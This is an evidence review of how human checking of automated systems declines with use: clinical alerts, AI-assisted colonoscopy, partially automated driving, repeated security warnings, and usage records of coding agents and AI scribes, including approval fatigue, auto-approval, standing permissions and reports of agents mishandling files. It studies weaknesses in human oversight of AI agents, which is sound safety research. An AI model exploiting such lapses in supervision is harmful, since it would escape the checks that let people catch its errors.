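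Researchers rarely collect the data for this comparison. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts. Only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate, and only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The Wang, Ancker and Cha studies tracked responses over time but did not assess which alerts deserved a response. The estimate for 2014 includes that assessment but covers only one year.

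### Finding polyps without AI

Alert logs also don't record whether clinicians could have found a problem the software missed. Research on colonoscopy comes closer to measuring this ability. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking especially for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. A doctor who gets used to the marks might search less carefully herself and miss growths that the AI also misses.

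*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the AI was on for some days and off for others, so doctors who had started using it still performed many examinations without it. The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

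Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations with the AI. This was higher than the 22.4% they found without it in the same months, but no better than their rate before they started using AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials comparing examinations with and without AI may overstate its benefit if doctors who use it become worse at working without it.

If AI did cause the fall, a change in effort is a more likely reason than a loss of skill. The analysis includes 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 per doctor, and the doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognize an adenoma so quickly. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it. Such a change could begin within weeks and might be easier to reverse than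 a loss of skill.

The doctors also became much busier. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program for the year, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The additional patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but this adjustment could not remove any effect of hurrying.

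Two other results make the fall less alarming. The two centers with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, which could be regression to the mean, where unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.062 and 0.063), although these are so rare that the study could have missed a moderate change.

Critics have focused on the before-and-after design. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients among the possible explanations.

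A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found that over three years, doctors did not get worse at finding adenomas without AI. It followed a center that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023, half with AI and half without, in patients matched on their characteristics. Doctors who had already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved, while the others did not change significantly.

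Three years is a much better test of lasting effects than three months. But *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, notes that the study took place at a single center and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The study also compared examinations with and without AI, not doctors who used AI with doctors who never did, so it doesn't rule out that the stronger doctors would have improved even more if they had never used it.

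A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out another result in Okumura and colleagues' data. Doctors found significantly more large adenomas in the examinations without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to tiny growths. If so, the main danger would be in how they search while the AI is on. However, patients were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of examination, so those examined without AI may have had more cancers to find. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial, reduces the influence of tiny growths by counting only examinations that find a polyp of at least 5 mm.

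These AI systems are themselves a kind of alert. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a survey of 124 doctors in the hospital network for American veterans. Half thought the system marked too many harmless spots, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. Both problems can occur in the same examination if a doctor dismisses a mark because earlier ones were false, and looks only briefly at the unmarked bowel because she expects the AI to mark anything important.

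## Field trials that filmed drivers and tracked responses to security warnings

Many new cars can drive along a highway using adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance from the car ahead, and lane centering, which steers to keep the car in its lane. This combination is called partial automation, or Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). Drivers must check the system by watching the road the whole time, and take over if it makes a mistake. A camera can record when they stop watching, whereas a hospital's alert log records only clicks and times. Researchers have also used eye tracking and phone software to follow people's responses to security warnings over days and weeks.

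### Four weeks in a borrowed car

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent Volvo S90 sedans to ten volunteers for *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. The cars had a partial automation system called Pilot Assist, which drivers could use when they liked. Video showed when they handled a phone or the car's controls and when they took both hands off the wheel. The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more they did these things.

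The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which carried out the trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later found mistakes in how staff had coded the video. In a correction to its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS raised its estimate for signs of disengagement from more than 2 times to more than 3 times, and its estimate for taking both hands off the wheel from 12 times to 17 times. IIHS described the 17 as a change since the start of the trial, but in a later paper a figure of about 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving, and the change over time is about 9.6.

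The later paper, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), adds two groups of drivers to the original ten, now called group A. Group B has another ten drivers and group C has nine. Distraction here means using the hands and eyes for something other than driving, such as a phone, the car's screen, food or grooming. The analysis covers 138.8 hours of driving on highways and similar roads.

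| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Time distracted in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Time distracted in manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
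| Both hands off with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Both hands off with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

In groups A and B, distraction while using Pilot Assist more than tripled between the first two weeks and the last two. Group C's drivers were distracted about a third of the time throughout. Hands-off driving rose sharply only in group A, and drivers in group B hardly ever drove hands-off.

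Reagan and colleagues compared the odds of each behavior, meaning the time spent doing it divided by the time spent not doing it. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

| Odds ratio | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 against weeks 1–2 | 3.28 (0.96–11.2) | 4.37 (1.20–15.8) | 0.91 (0.69–1.21) |
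| Distraction with Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 1–2 | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) |
| Distraction with Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 3–4 | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) |
| Hands off with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 against weeks 1–2 | 9.55 (2.73–33.4) | Too rare to estimate | 1.16 (0.26–5.14) |
| Hands off with Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 3–4 | 17.4 (3.44–87.9) | Too rare to estimate | 8.44 (2.55–27.0) |

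Some of these figures have wide intervals because they are based on so little driving. Group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in the last two weeks, so 6.2% is less than four minutes of hands-off driving, or about 20 episodes averaging 11 seconds. Group B's increase came entirely from eating, grooming and similar activities, which took up 24% of about 36 minutes, or roughly nine minutes among ten people. One driver's long meal could account for much of that time. The same drivers used their phones and the car's screen less than before.

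Distraction could also have risen without any driver becoming less careful. Reagan and colleagues think some drivers tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then stopped using it. If so, the later recordings of its use would come mostly from drivers who had been relaxed about it from the start.

The cameras recorded attention but could not show whether a driver would have noticed a mistake by the car. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that tested this. Drivers busy with another task did not recover when the automation failed unexpectedly, even though the researchers had told them to watch for a failure.

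### Two software updates

Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the trial, although the researchers had not asked them to. Before the first update, which came between groups A and B, the car stopped steering in tunnels, on sharp curves and where lane markings were poor on a 60-mile route. After the update, it steered almost continuously on that route. The second update, between groups B and C, made the reminders to hold the wheel more noticeable.

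The first update offers a rough test of whether people watch a more reliable system less. Group B was more distracted than group A, as that idea predicts, by 1.7 percentage points in the first two weeks and 5.9 in the last two. But with so few drivers, differences this small could easily be due to chance, and group B did less hands-off driving than group A. The update also changed how often the system was available, which is only one part of reliability. When the older version stopped steering, drivers had to take over at once, which regularly reminded them of its limits. A less obvious mistake, such as drifting toward the wrong lane, would not have given them the same reminder.

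The largest difference is between groups B and C, and it cannot be due to the first update, because both groups had the improved steering. The more noticeable reminders should have made group C more attentive, and may have shortened its hands-off episodes, which averaged about 4 seconds in the last two weeks, compared with 11 in group A. But group C was still distracted over four times as often as group B in the first two weeks.

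Two other changes could explain this. The researchers taught groups A and B about the system's limits, but with group C they emphasized its benefits and demonstrated the system before each participant tried it. They also added a recruitment rule for group C requiring at least 100 miles of highway driving a week. Drivers in group C used Pilot Assist for 25.9 hours, compared with 2.6 in group A and 3.0 in group B. The trial cannot separate the effects of training, mileage and software. A general tendency to get distracted is unlikely to explain the result, because group C drivers were only slightly more distracted than the others when driving manually.

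In the published version, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggest that frequent driving in conditions that suit the system may lead to distraction sooner. The hours of use fit this idea. Drivers in group C averaged about two hours with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, while drivers in group A used it for about 16 minutes in the whole trial. Group C could therefore have become less attentive within its first few days, a change that a two-week average would hide.

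### Six to eight weeks of commuting in Utah

For *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) followed 30 drivers who had never used partial automation. Each drove one of five car models to work for six to eight weeks, with test drives on two highways before and after this period. During each test drive, a device buzzed against the driver's skin about 200 times, and the driver pressed a switch after each buzz. People respond more slowly when driving takes more of their attention. The drivers took an average of 354 milliseconds to respond in a parked car and 450 on the road.

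| Average response time (milliseconds) | First test | After 6–8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler highway, manual | 431 | 419 |
| Simpler highway, automation on | 476 | 439 |
| More demanding highway, manual | 435 | 434 |
| More demanding highway, automation on | 483 | 479 |

At first, drivers responded about 45 milliseconds more slowly with the automation on than when driving manually. Strayer and colleagues take this to mean that the drivers were paying more attention to the road with the automation on. After the weeks of commuting, the difference had shrunk to 20 milliseconds on the simpler highway but was still 45 milliseconds on the other. Under the cost-benefit account, drivers should do roughly this, relaxing only where the road is easy.

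Drivers may also have responded more slowly because they were concentrating on unfamiliar buttons and dashboard symbols, which would take less effort with practice. Recordings of brain activity showed no change. A researcher sat in the car and drivers wore electrodes on their heads, so the drivers may have behaved more carefully than usual.

Cameras filmed the same drivers alone on ordinary commutes. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, added a comparison that the Volvo trial lacked by telling drivers to leave the automation off on one randomly chosen workday each week. The comparison matters because drivers choose when to use automation, and they used it less in heavy traffic, bad weather and other difficult conditions. Sensible drivers also leave their phones alone in those conditions, so automation could appear to cause distraction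 when both just occur more on easy roads.

On days when drivers could choose whether to use the automation, they texted more with it on than off. But when Cooper and colleagues compared driving with automation to driving on days when the researchers had forbidden it, listening to the radio was the only distraction clearly more common with automation. The Volvo trial compared Pilot Assist only with manual driving that people had chosen, so it may have overstated how much the system itself distracted them.

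Phone use rose over the weeks whether the automation was on or off. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* also notes that texting was unusually rare in the first week, which might account for the entire increase in texting. Drivers in an unfamiliar car with a camera facing them may have started out more careful than usual. If a study uses the first week as its baseline, a return to normal can look like a decline in checking.

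The frequency of the cars' warnings is better evidence of a decline in attention. Four of the five models warned drivers who put too little pressure on the wheel, and the fifth warned drivers who looked away from the road. Among drivers who received any warnings, they became more frequent over the weeks. Some drivers treated them as a nuisance to silence with a touch of the wheel or a glance at the road. A driver who has learned to do this can stop keeping track of their own attention and wait for the car to warn them. But a light grip can set off the warning even if the driver is watching the road, and only 12 of the 30 drivers supplied video in the eighth week.

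The Utah results are less worrying than those from Massachusetts. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) also describes findings in the wider literature as mixed.

### Security warnings over a working week

Computers often use the same window each time they warn users about dangers such as unsafe websites and suspicious files. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), tested how quickly people stop looking at these windows. On five consecutive days, 15 people lay in a brain scanner and rated the severity of warnings while a camera tracked their eyes. They saw each of 40 warnings four times a day, for three seconds each time. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The rest appeared in four versions, with an added symbol, a red background, a shaking movement or a zoom effect.

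Participants made an average of 9.1 fixations (points where the eyes rest) per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a fall of 19%. Fixations also fell with each repetition within a day, and activity in visual areas of the brain fell. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. Within a day, fixations on them fell by about 0.20 with each further viewing, compared with about 0.31 for warnings that stayed the same.

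As with the catheter alert in Singapore, people may have looked less only because they recognized the warning. Participants also saw 260 images a day, far more than anyone would in ordinary life, and did not have to decide whether to obey a warning. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people could pay less attention to warnings and still respond safely.

### Three weeks of risky apps

To test this, Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment on students' own Android phones. On each of 15 weekdays, the students chose, installed and ranked three apps from an online store. They believed the store had nothing to do with the researchers, who had built it. Before each installation, a window listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their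 browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before they started.

The risky permissions were in effect planted errors, so the experiment is unusually relevant to checking AI outputs. The window looked familiar, but its contents changed, and the student had to read them to find the problem.

Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part long enough for the analysis. Those whose window always looked the same rejected 87% of risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. For those whose window kept changing, the share fell from 87% to 76%. These students saw 16 designs, half of them animated, and the software switched to a new set of four every four days.

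More than a third of the windows (2,695 of 7,248) listed a risky permission, yet the students came to miss nearly half of the risky permissions. Because these were common, the decline cannot be explained by the prevalence effect from visual search, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. This would be a "crying wolf" effect, or a reasonable response to experience, rather than habituation. Vance and colleagues reply that the students with changing windows had the same experience and still rejected many more risky apps. Since the two groups differed only in how the window looked, this comparison supports habituation as one cause. It doesn't explain why rejections fell by 11 percentage points even among students with changing windows. Some students may also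 have tired of the assigned task, which would have made them less careful regardless of how the window looked.

### How fast attention falls and what rest restores

Attention to a repeated warning can fall almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a large drop in visual activity at the second exposure. Behavior changed more slowly in the phone experiment. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each fixed-design window reduced the odds of rejecting the next risky app by about 2.7%. At that rate, the odds halve after 26 windows, or about five and a half weekdays at the students' average of 4.74 windows a day. With changing designs, halving takes about 58 windows, or just over 12 weekdays.

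These speeds are closer to what theories based on number of uses predict than to the median of 66 days that Lally and colleagues found for a new daily habit. However, the phone experiment cannot separate the effect of uses from that of days, because nearly everyone saw a similar number of windows each day. The Volvo trial, in which exposure varied, offers only weak support for the number of uses, because group C also differed in training.

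The scanner experiment suggests that short-term drops in attention add up over days. Between the first and fourth viewing of a warning on the same day, the number of times participants fixated on it fell by about 0.76. By the next morning it had recovered by 0.37, about half. A remaining loss of about 0.4 a day adds up to 1.6 fixations over four nights, close to the measured fall of 1.75 over the week. Overnight rest therefore slowed the decline but did not stop it. Changing the warnings' appearance did not increase the recovery.

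Rest also helped on the phones, where the odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more. For example, a student who had been rejecting 70% would reject about 84%. The estimate is imprecise and only just statistically significant. Vance and colleagues attribute the recovery to people gradually forgetting what the warning looks like, a process the four theories of checking leave out. No one in these studies took a long break from a tool, so the studies cannot show whether a two-week vacation would restore attention completely.

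People differed greatly on all these measures. Drivers in Utah used automation for between 25% and 99% of the recorded time. Those who received attention warnings got from one every half hour to nearly two a minute. In the phone experiment, lasting differences between students accounted for about two and a half times as much of the variation in their responses as the number of windows, window design and rest combined. A small group's average can therefore depend heavily on one person. In the last two weeks of group C's trial, one driver, who sometimes steered with a leg, accounted for 87% of the hands-off driving with adaptive cruise control alone.

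## Usage records of AI tools

The field trials followed about a hundred people at most, but AI companies can record how millions of people respond to a tool's output, often from the first day of use. Most published records come from programming and writing up medical visits. These records show what people approved, changed or stopped, but rarely whether the output was right.

### Approval prompts and interruptions

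A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work on a person's computer. It reads and changes files and runs commands, some of which could delete data or send it to strangers. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. In these requests, called approval prompts, the user sees the command and approves or rejects it. An automatic check then began to replace most of them.

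Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" again and again stop paying close attention. Users can also avoid the prompts by granting a standing permission for all future commands of a certain kind, or by turning on full auto-approval for a whole session. In both cases they can still watch the agent and interrupt it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions fully auto-approved about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.

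The company thinks users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The competing interpretation is that experienced users check less of what the agent does, and that their extra interruptions only partly make up for this.

More interruptions would fit either reading. A user who gets prompts can stop a bad command by rejecting it, but once she turns the prompts off, she can only interrupt. Suppose each turn contains three prompts and she rejects 3% of them. She then rejects something in about 9% of turns (1 − 0.97³). If she turns off the prompts and her interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, that four-point rise replaces less than half of the nine points of rejections she lost. With only one prompt per turn, she would have lost three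 points of rejections, which is less than the rise in interruptions. Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts per turn.

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. When Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 of them by reason, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had already received enough help. Anthropic also says that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer new users toward approving each step.

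A survey offers some support for the view that developers who give coding agents more freedom also supervise them less. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. They compared the freedom developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with their use of 10 safeguards, such as restricting which files an agent can reach. If developers who gave agents more freedom supervised them in other ways, they should have used more safeguards, but none of the 110 pairs showed a significant association. These developers also tended to approve more actions without close review.

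The survey asked people about themselves only once, so it cannot show whether anyone had changed. It does show that people who check one kind of output carefully may neglect another. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference could be due to chance.

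*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a public record that no AI company controls, with almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who chose to publish their logs. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project rose from under 20% to over 50%. Yet the rate at which Claude Code users interrupted the agent stayed stable, at about 4.5% of turns. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts, and did so about as often when it wrote all the code.

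These programmers were active but still let flaws through. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote almost everything, compared with 0.15 when human and agent shared the writing, though the projects may have differed in other ways. The stable interruption rate is consistent with Anthropic's rising one, because Baumann and colleagues tracked the rate over calendar time while new users kept joining.

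To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to know which actions were mistakes. They could grade a random sample of actions for harm without knowing how experienced the user was, then calculate what share of the harmful ones users stopped by any means. If supervision has only changed form, the same users should stop at least as large a share in their 500th session as in their tenth, on tasks of similar difficulty. Interruptions within seconds of a wrong action would also suggest that the user was watching, since someone who has left the agent alone finds out after the damage. Planted errors would give a more direct answer. Anthropic has run an experiment with planted dangerous commands, but the participants were paid testers who weren't working on their own projects.

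### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company says this suggests many users are clicking by reflex. But most commands are safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all prompts.

An approval rate doesn't show whether a programmer catches dangerous commands. Suppose two programmers each see 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands, and each rejects 30, for an approval rate of 97%. One rejects all 10 dangerous commands and 20 others that she would rather run differently. The other approves all 10 dangerous commands and rejects 30 harmless ones because they look slow or unfamiliar. Hospital override rates have the same weakness.

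Anthropic had earlier put the approval rate at 93%. If that figure is comparable to the later 97%, the share of rejected prompts fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, and the population of users was changing too.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. They can accept a plan as easily as a command, so they are evidently not approving whatever the agent puts in front of them. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the public logs, where the step in which the agent finishes planning and asks to proceed made up 0.1% of its actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption.

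Users may have good reasons to spend more effort on plans than on individual commands. They usually care more about what the agent builds than about which commands it runs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Rejecting a bad plan also saves more time than rejecting one command.

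Commands can also be hard to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of how software practitioners respond to permission requests, describes research showing that users may not understand what they are approving even when a prompt asks them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the script contains. A programmer could read such prompts carefully and still not know what she had approved, which would give her a high check rate but a low catch rate.

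Habituation could also explain the gap, because plans are much rarer than commands. In the logs that Baumann and colleagues analyzed, the agents completed 2,966 plans in almost 2 million actions, about one per 670 actions, so most users have had little chance to get used to plans. If habituation is responsible, a user should reject prompts less often as she sees more of them, even when the share of bad commands stays the same. The 97% is an overall rate, so we can't tell from it whether this happens in ordinary use. But in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers blocked a smaller share of them later in a session.

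### Permissions that last

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created at least one standing permission for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. Anthropic says this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some permissions are much broader than they look. A rule that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything, because it can write the program itself.

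About 62% of users had also avoided permission prompts in other ways, by using the mode that bypasses them or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. Of all interactive sessions, 25% started in bypass mode.

The growth in standing permissions may not reflect greater willingness to grant them, because a rule stays in the settings file until someone removes it. If 2% of users without a rule created one each week and nobody deleted any, about 18% would have one after ten weeks and 65% after a year, with no change in willingness. Detecting such a change would require measuring what share of users without a rule create their first one each week, and whether that share rises with experience.

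A standing permission immediately ends the user's checking of that kind of command, whatever her reason for creating it, whereas someone who tires of prompts may look at each one only a little less carefully. A rational user might also stop suddenly after enough clean checks. But unlike a fresh decision, the rule stays in force if the agent later gets worse or the user moves to a project with more valuable files. She also no longer sees the commands that might have changed her mind, as the missing-feedback account describes.

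*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval had contributed in 80 of them. People file these reports only when something goes wrong, so the figure does not show how often automatic approval causes harm. Some users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of approval prompts per session.

### How much of an AI-drafted note doctors change

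An AI scribe records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor can edit before signing. Because the software can compare the draft with the signed note, hospitals can measure how much doctors edit the drafts over months of use.

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, uses the longest such usage record in the United States. The record covers 1,868 physicians in an academic health network from May 2024 to November 2025. The network gave physicians access to the AI scribe Abridge at different times, without telling them the exact date in advance.

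This staggered start is useful because the software improved during the study. In any month, some physicians were new to the scribe while others had used it for most of a year, and both groups probably had about the same version. The model compares each physician with her own first month and removes changes that affected everyone in a given calendar month. In principle, it can separate the effect of experience from the effect of better drafts, although Abridge gave new versions to a small group of early adopters first.

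According to the model, the share of AI text that physicians kept unmodified was 4.0 percentage points higher in months 2 to 5 than in the first month, and 10.8 points higher in months 6 to 12. Among primary care physicians, it was 30.5 points higher in months 6 to 12.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with the unadjusted figures in the same paper, which stay between about 80% and 90% throughout. Primary care physicians kept about 80% to 85% of the text from the start, so a gain of 30.5 points would take them past 100%. One possible explanation is that the analysis of experience counts the months before physicians had the scribe as 0% acceptance. If so, part of the reported gain comes from physicians starting to use the scribe, not from experienced users editing less. The analysis uses 27,639 observations, exactly as many as a before-and-after comparison in which acceptance jumps by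 80.7 points, and that comparison appears to count those months as 0%.

The unadjusted figures, which stayed flat, are therefore more reliable than the 10.8-point figure, and they suggest little change. But they cover only the notes that physicians kept. A physician who learned to discard bad drafts would appear to accept more of the scribe's text, even if she read every draft as closely as before.

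A much smaller pilot found that doctors differ widely in how much they edit AI-generated notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, for two months in 2024. In the 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of notes unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Carefulness alone cannot explain this range, because editing also differed by specialty, with a median of 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine).

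The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors, finding no problem in 68% and an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3%. If the other notes were of similar quality, doctors could have left about two thirds of them unedited without missing an error. They left far fewer, so many of their edits must have been for reasons other than fixing errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often shortened and rearranged drafts. Doctors may therefore stop polishing the style but keep checking the facts, or fix the style of every note and still overlook a wrong dose.

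*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) found no decline in editing among 1,295 clinicians in Sweden. The median editing time for edited notes was 84.0 seconds in clinicians' first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards. The share of notes left unedited was 42.4% in the first two months and 41.2% afterwards. This is the best evidence here against a slow decline over months, because it covers many clinicians and compares their early and later use.

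A fast decline could still have escaped notice. The clinicians averaged nearly 300 drafts each, so many may have settled into a routine well before the end of the second month. Editing time also covered only the period from the first change to the last, so it left out any reading beforehand. Clinicians had about five hours of training, the software required a review period before they could transfer a note, and managers could monitor how often they edited. These conditions may have helped them stay careful. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the scribe, although the person who did the analysis does not.

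### Better drafts or less checking

Even a clear fall in editing would have several possible explanations. The software may write better drafts, or doctors may learn to dictate better, for example by saying their findings aloud so that the scribe can include them. They may also be checking less. The following invented example assumes that doctors edit only drafts in which they notice an error:

| Per 100 notes | Drafts with an error | Corrected | Left unedited | Errors that get through |
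|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 20 | 18 | 82 | 2 |
| Later, with better drafts or better dictation | 11 | 10 | 90 | 1 |
| Later, with less checking | 20 | 10 | 90 | 10 |

Doctors leave 90 of 100 notes unedited in both later cases, but ten times as many errors get through if they do so because they are checking less. The editing record is the same in both cases, so to find out which one applies, someone would have to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings of the visits and count the remaining errors.

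Aslim and colleagues offer some evidence that physicians' dictation improved. They estimate that physicians recorded about three more minutes per note in months 6 to 12 than in the first month, which could have given the scribe more material. This estimate comes from the same kind of analysis as the acceptance figures and may have the same flaw. They also note that the mix of patients and physicians may have changed.

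Doctors can also learn where a tool works well. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that some used the drafts only for sections they considered reliable. As they learned which sections those were, they would keep more of the text they used, even if they checked it as carefully as before.

### Other records by length of use

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* tracked month by month, from October to December 2024, how often nurses in Taiwan revised AI drafts of the notes they leave for the next shift. At one hospital, the share of drafts that nurses revised rose from 51% to about 62% on the day shift but fell from 80% to about 60% on the night shift. Rates at another hospital stayed fairly stable. The day-shift increase suggests that nurses did not generally become less careful as they got used to the tool.

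Two sources describe how clinicians use AI-drafted replies to patients, but neither reports whether the same clinicians edited less after several months. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians used the draft as a template in 58% of cases, and those who kept more than a tenth of it used about 86% of its words. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real clinics, few clinicians used such drafts and nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent.

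For programmers, the closest equivalent to unedited text is the share of all agent-written code that ends up in their projects. This share rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release of the SWE-chat data to 59.4% in the September release. The number of projects also more than tripled, so much of the rise could come from different programmers. It could also come from better agents or less scrutiny, the two explanations Baumann and colleagues give for why people keep more code when the agent writes everything. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying an AI assistant's suggestions, but this too is a single average, so it can't show whether checking changed over time.

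Chatbot records show a different pattern. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) reproduces figures from Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), which compares people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users handed over a whole task with little discussion in 29.4% of conversations, compared with 38.1% among newer users. They more often refined the work with Claude over several exchanges (28.2% against 24.5%).

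Someone who goes back and forth with a chatbot sees more of its intermediate work and has more chances to notice mistakes, but may refine an answer without verifying it. The "validation" category, which rose from 4.4% to 5.6%, covers users asking Claude to check their work rather than users checking Claude's. The longer-standing users also used Claude more for their jobs and less for coursework, which could explain part of the difference.

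### Heavy users, changing models and company data

In most of these records, the new users and the experienced users are different groups of people. Anthropic's comparison of coding sessions, published on February 18, 2026, included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the publication date, a person had to average about five a day. People who use an agent this much may have been willing to auto-approve from the start. Plotting each user separately would show whether individuals changed or whether the cautious ones used the agent less.

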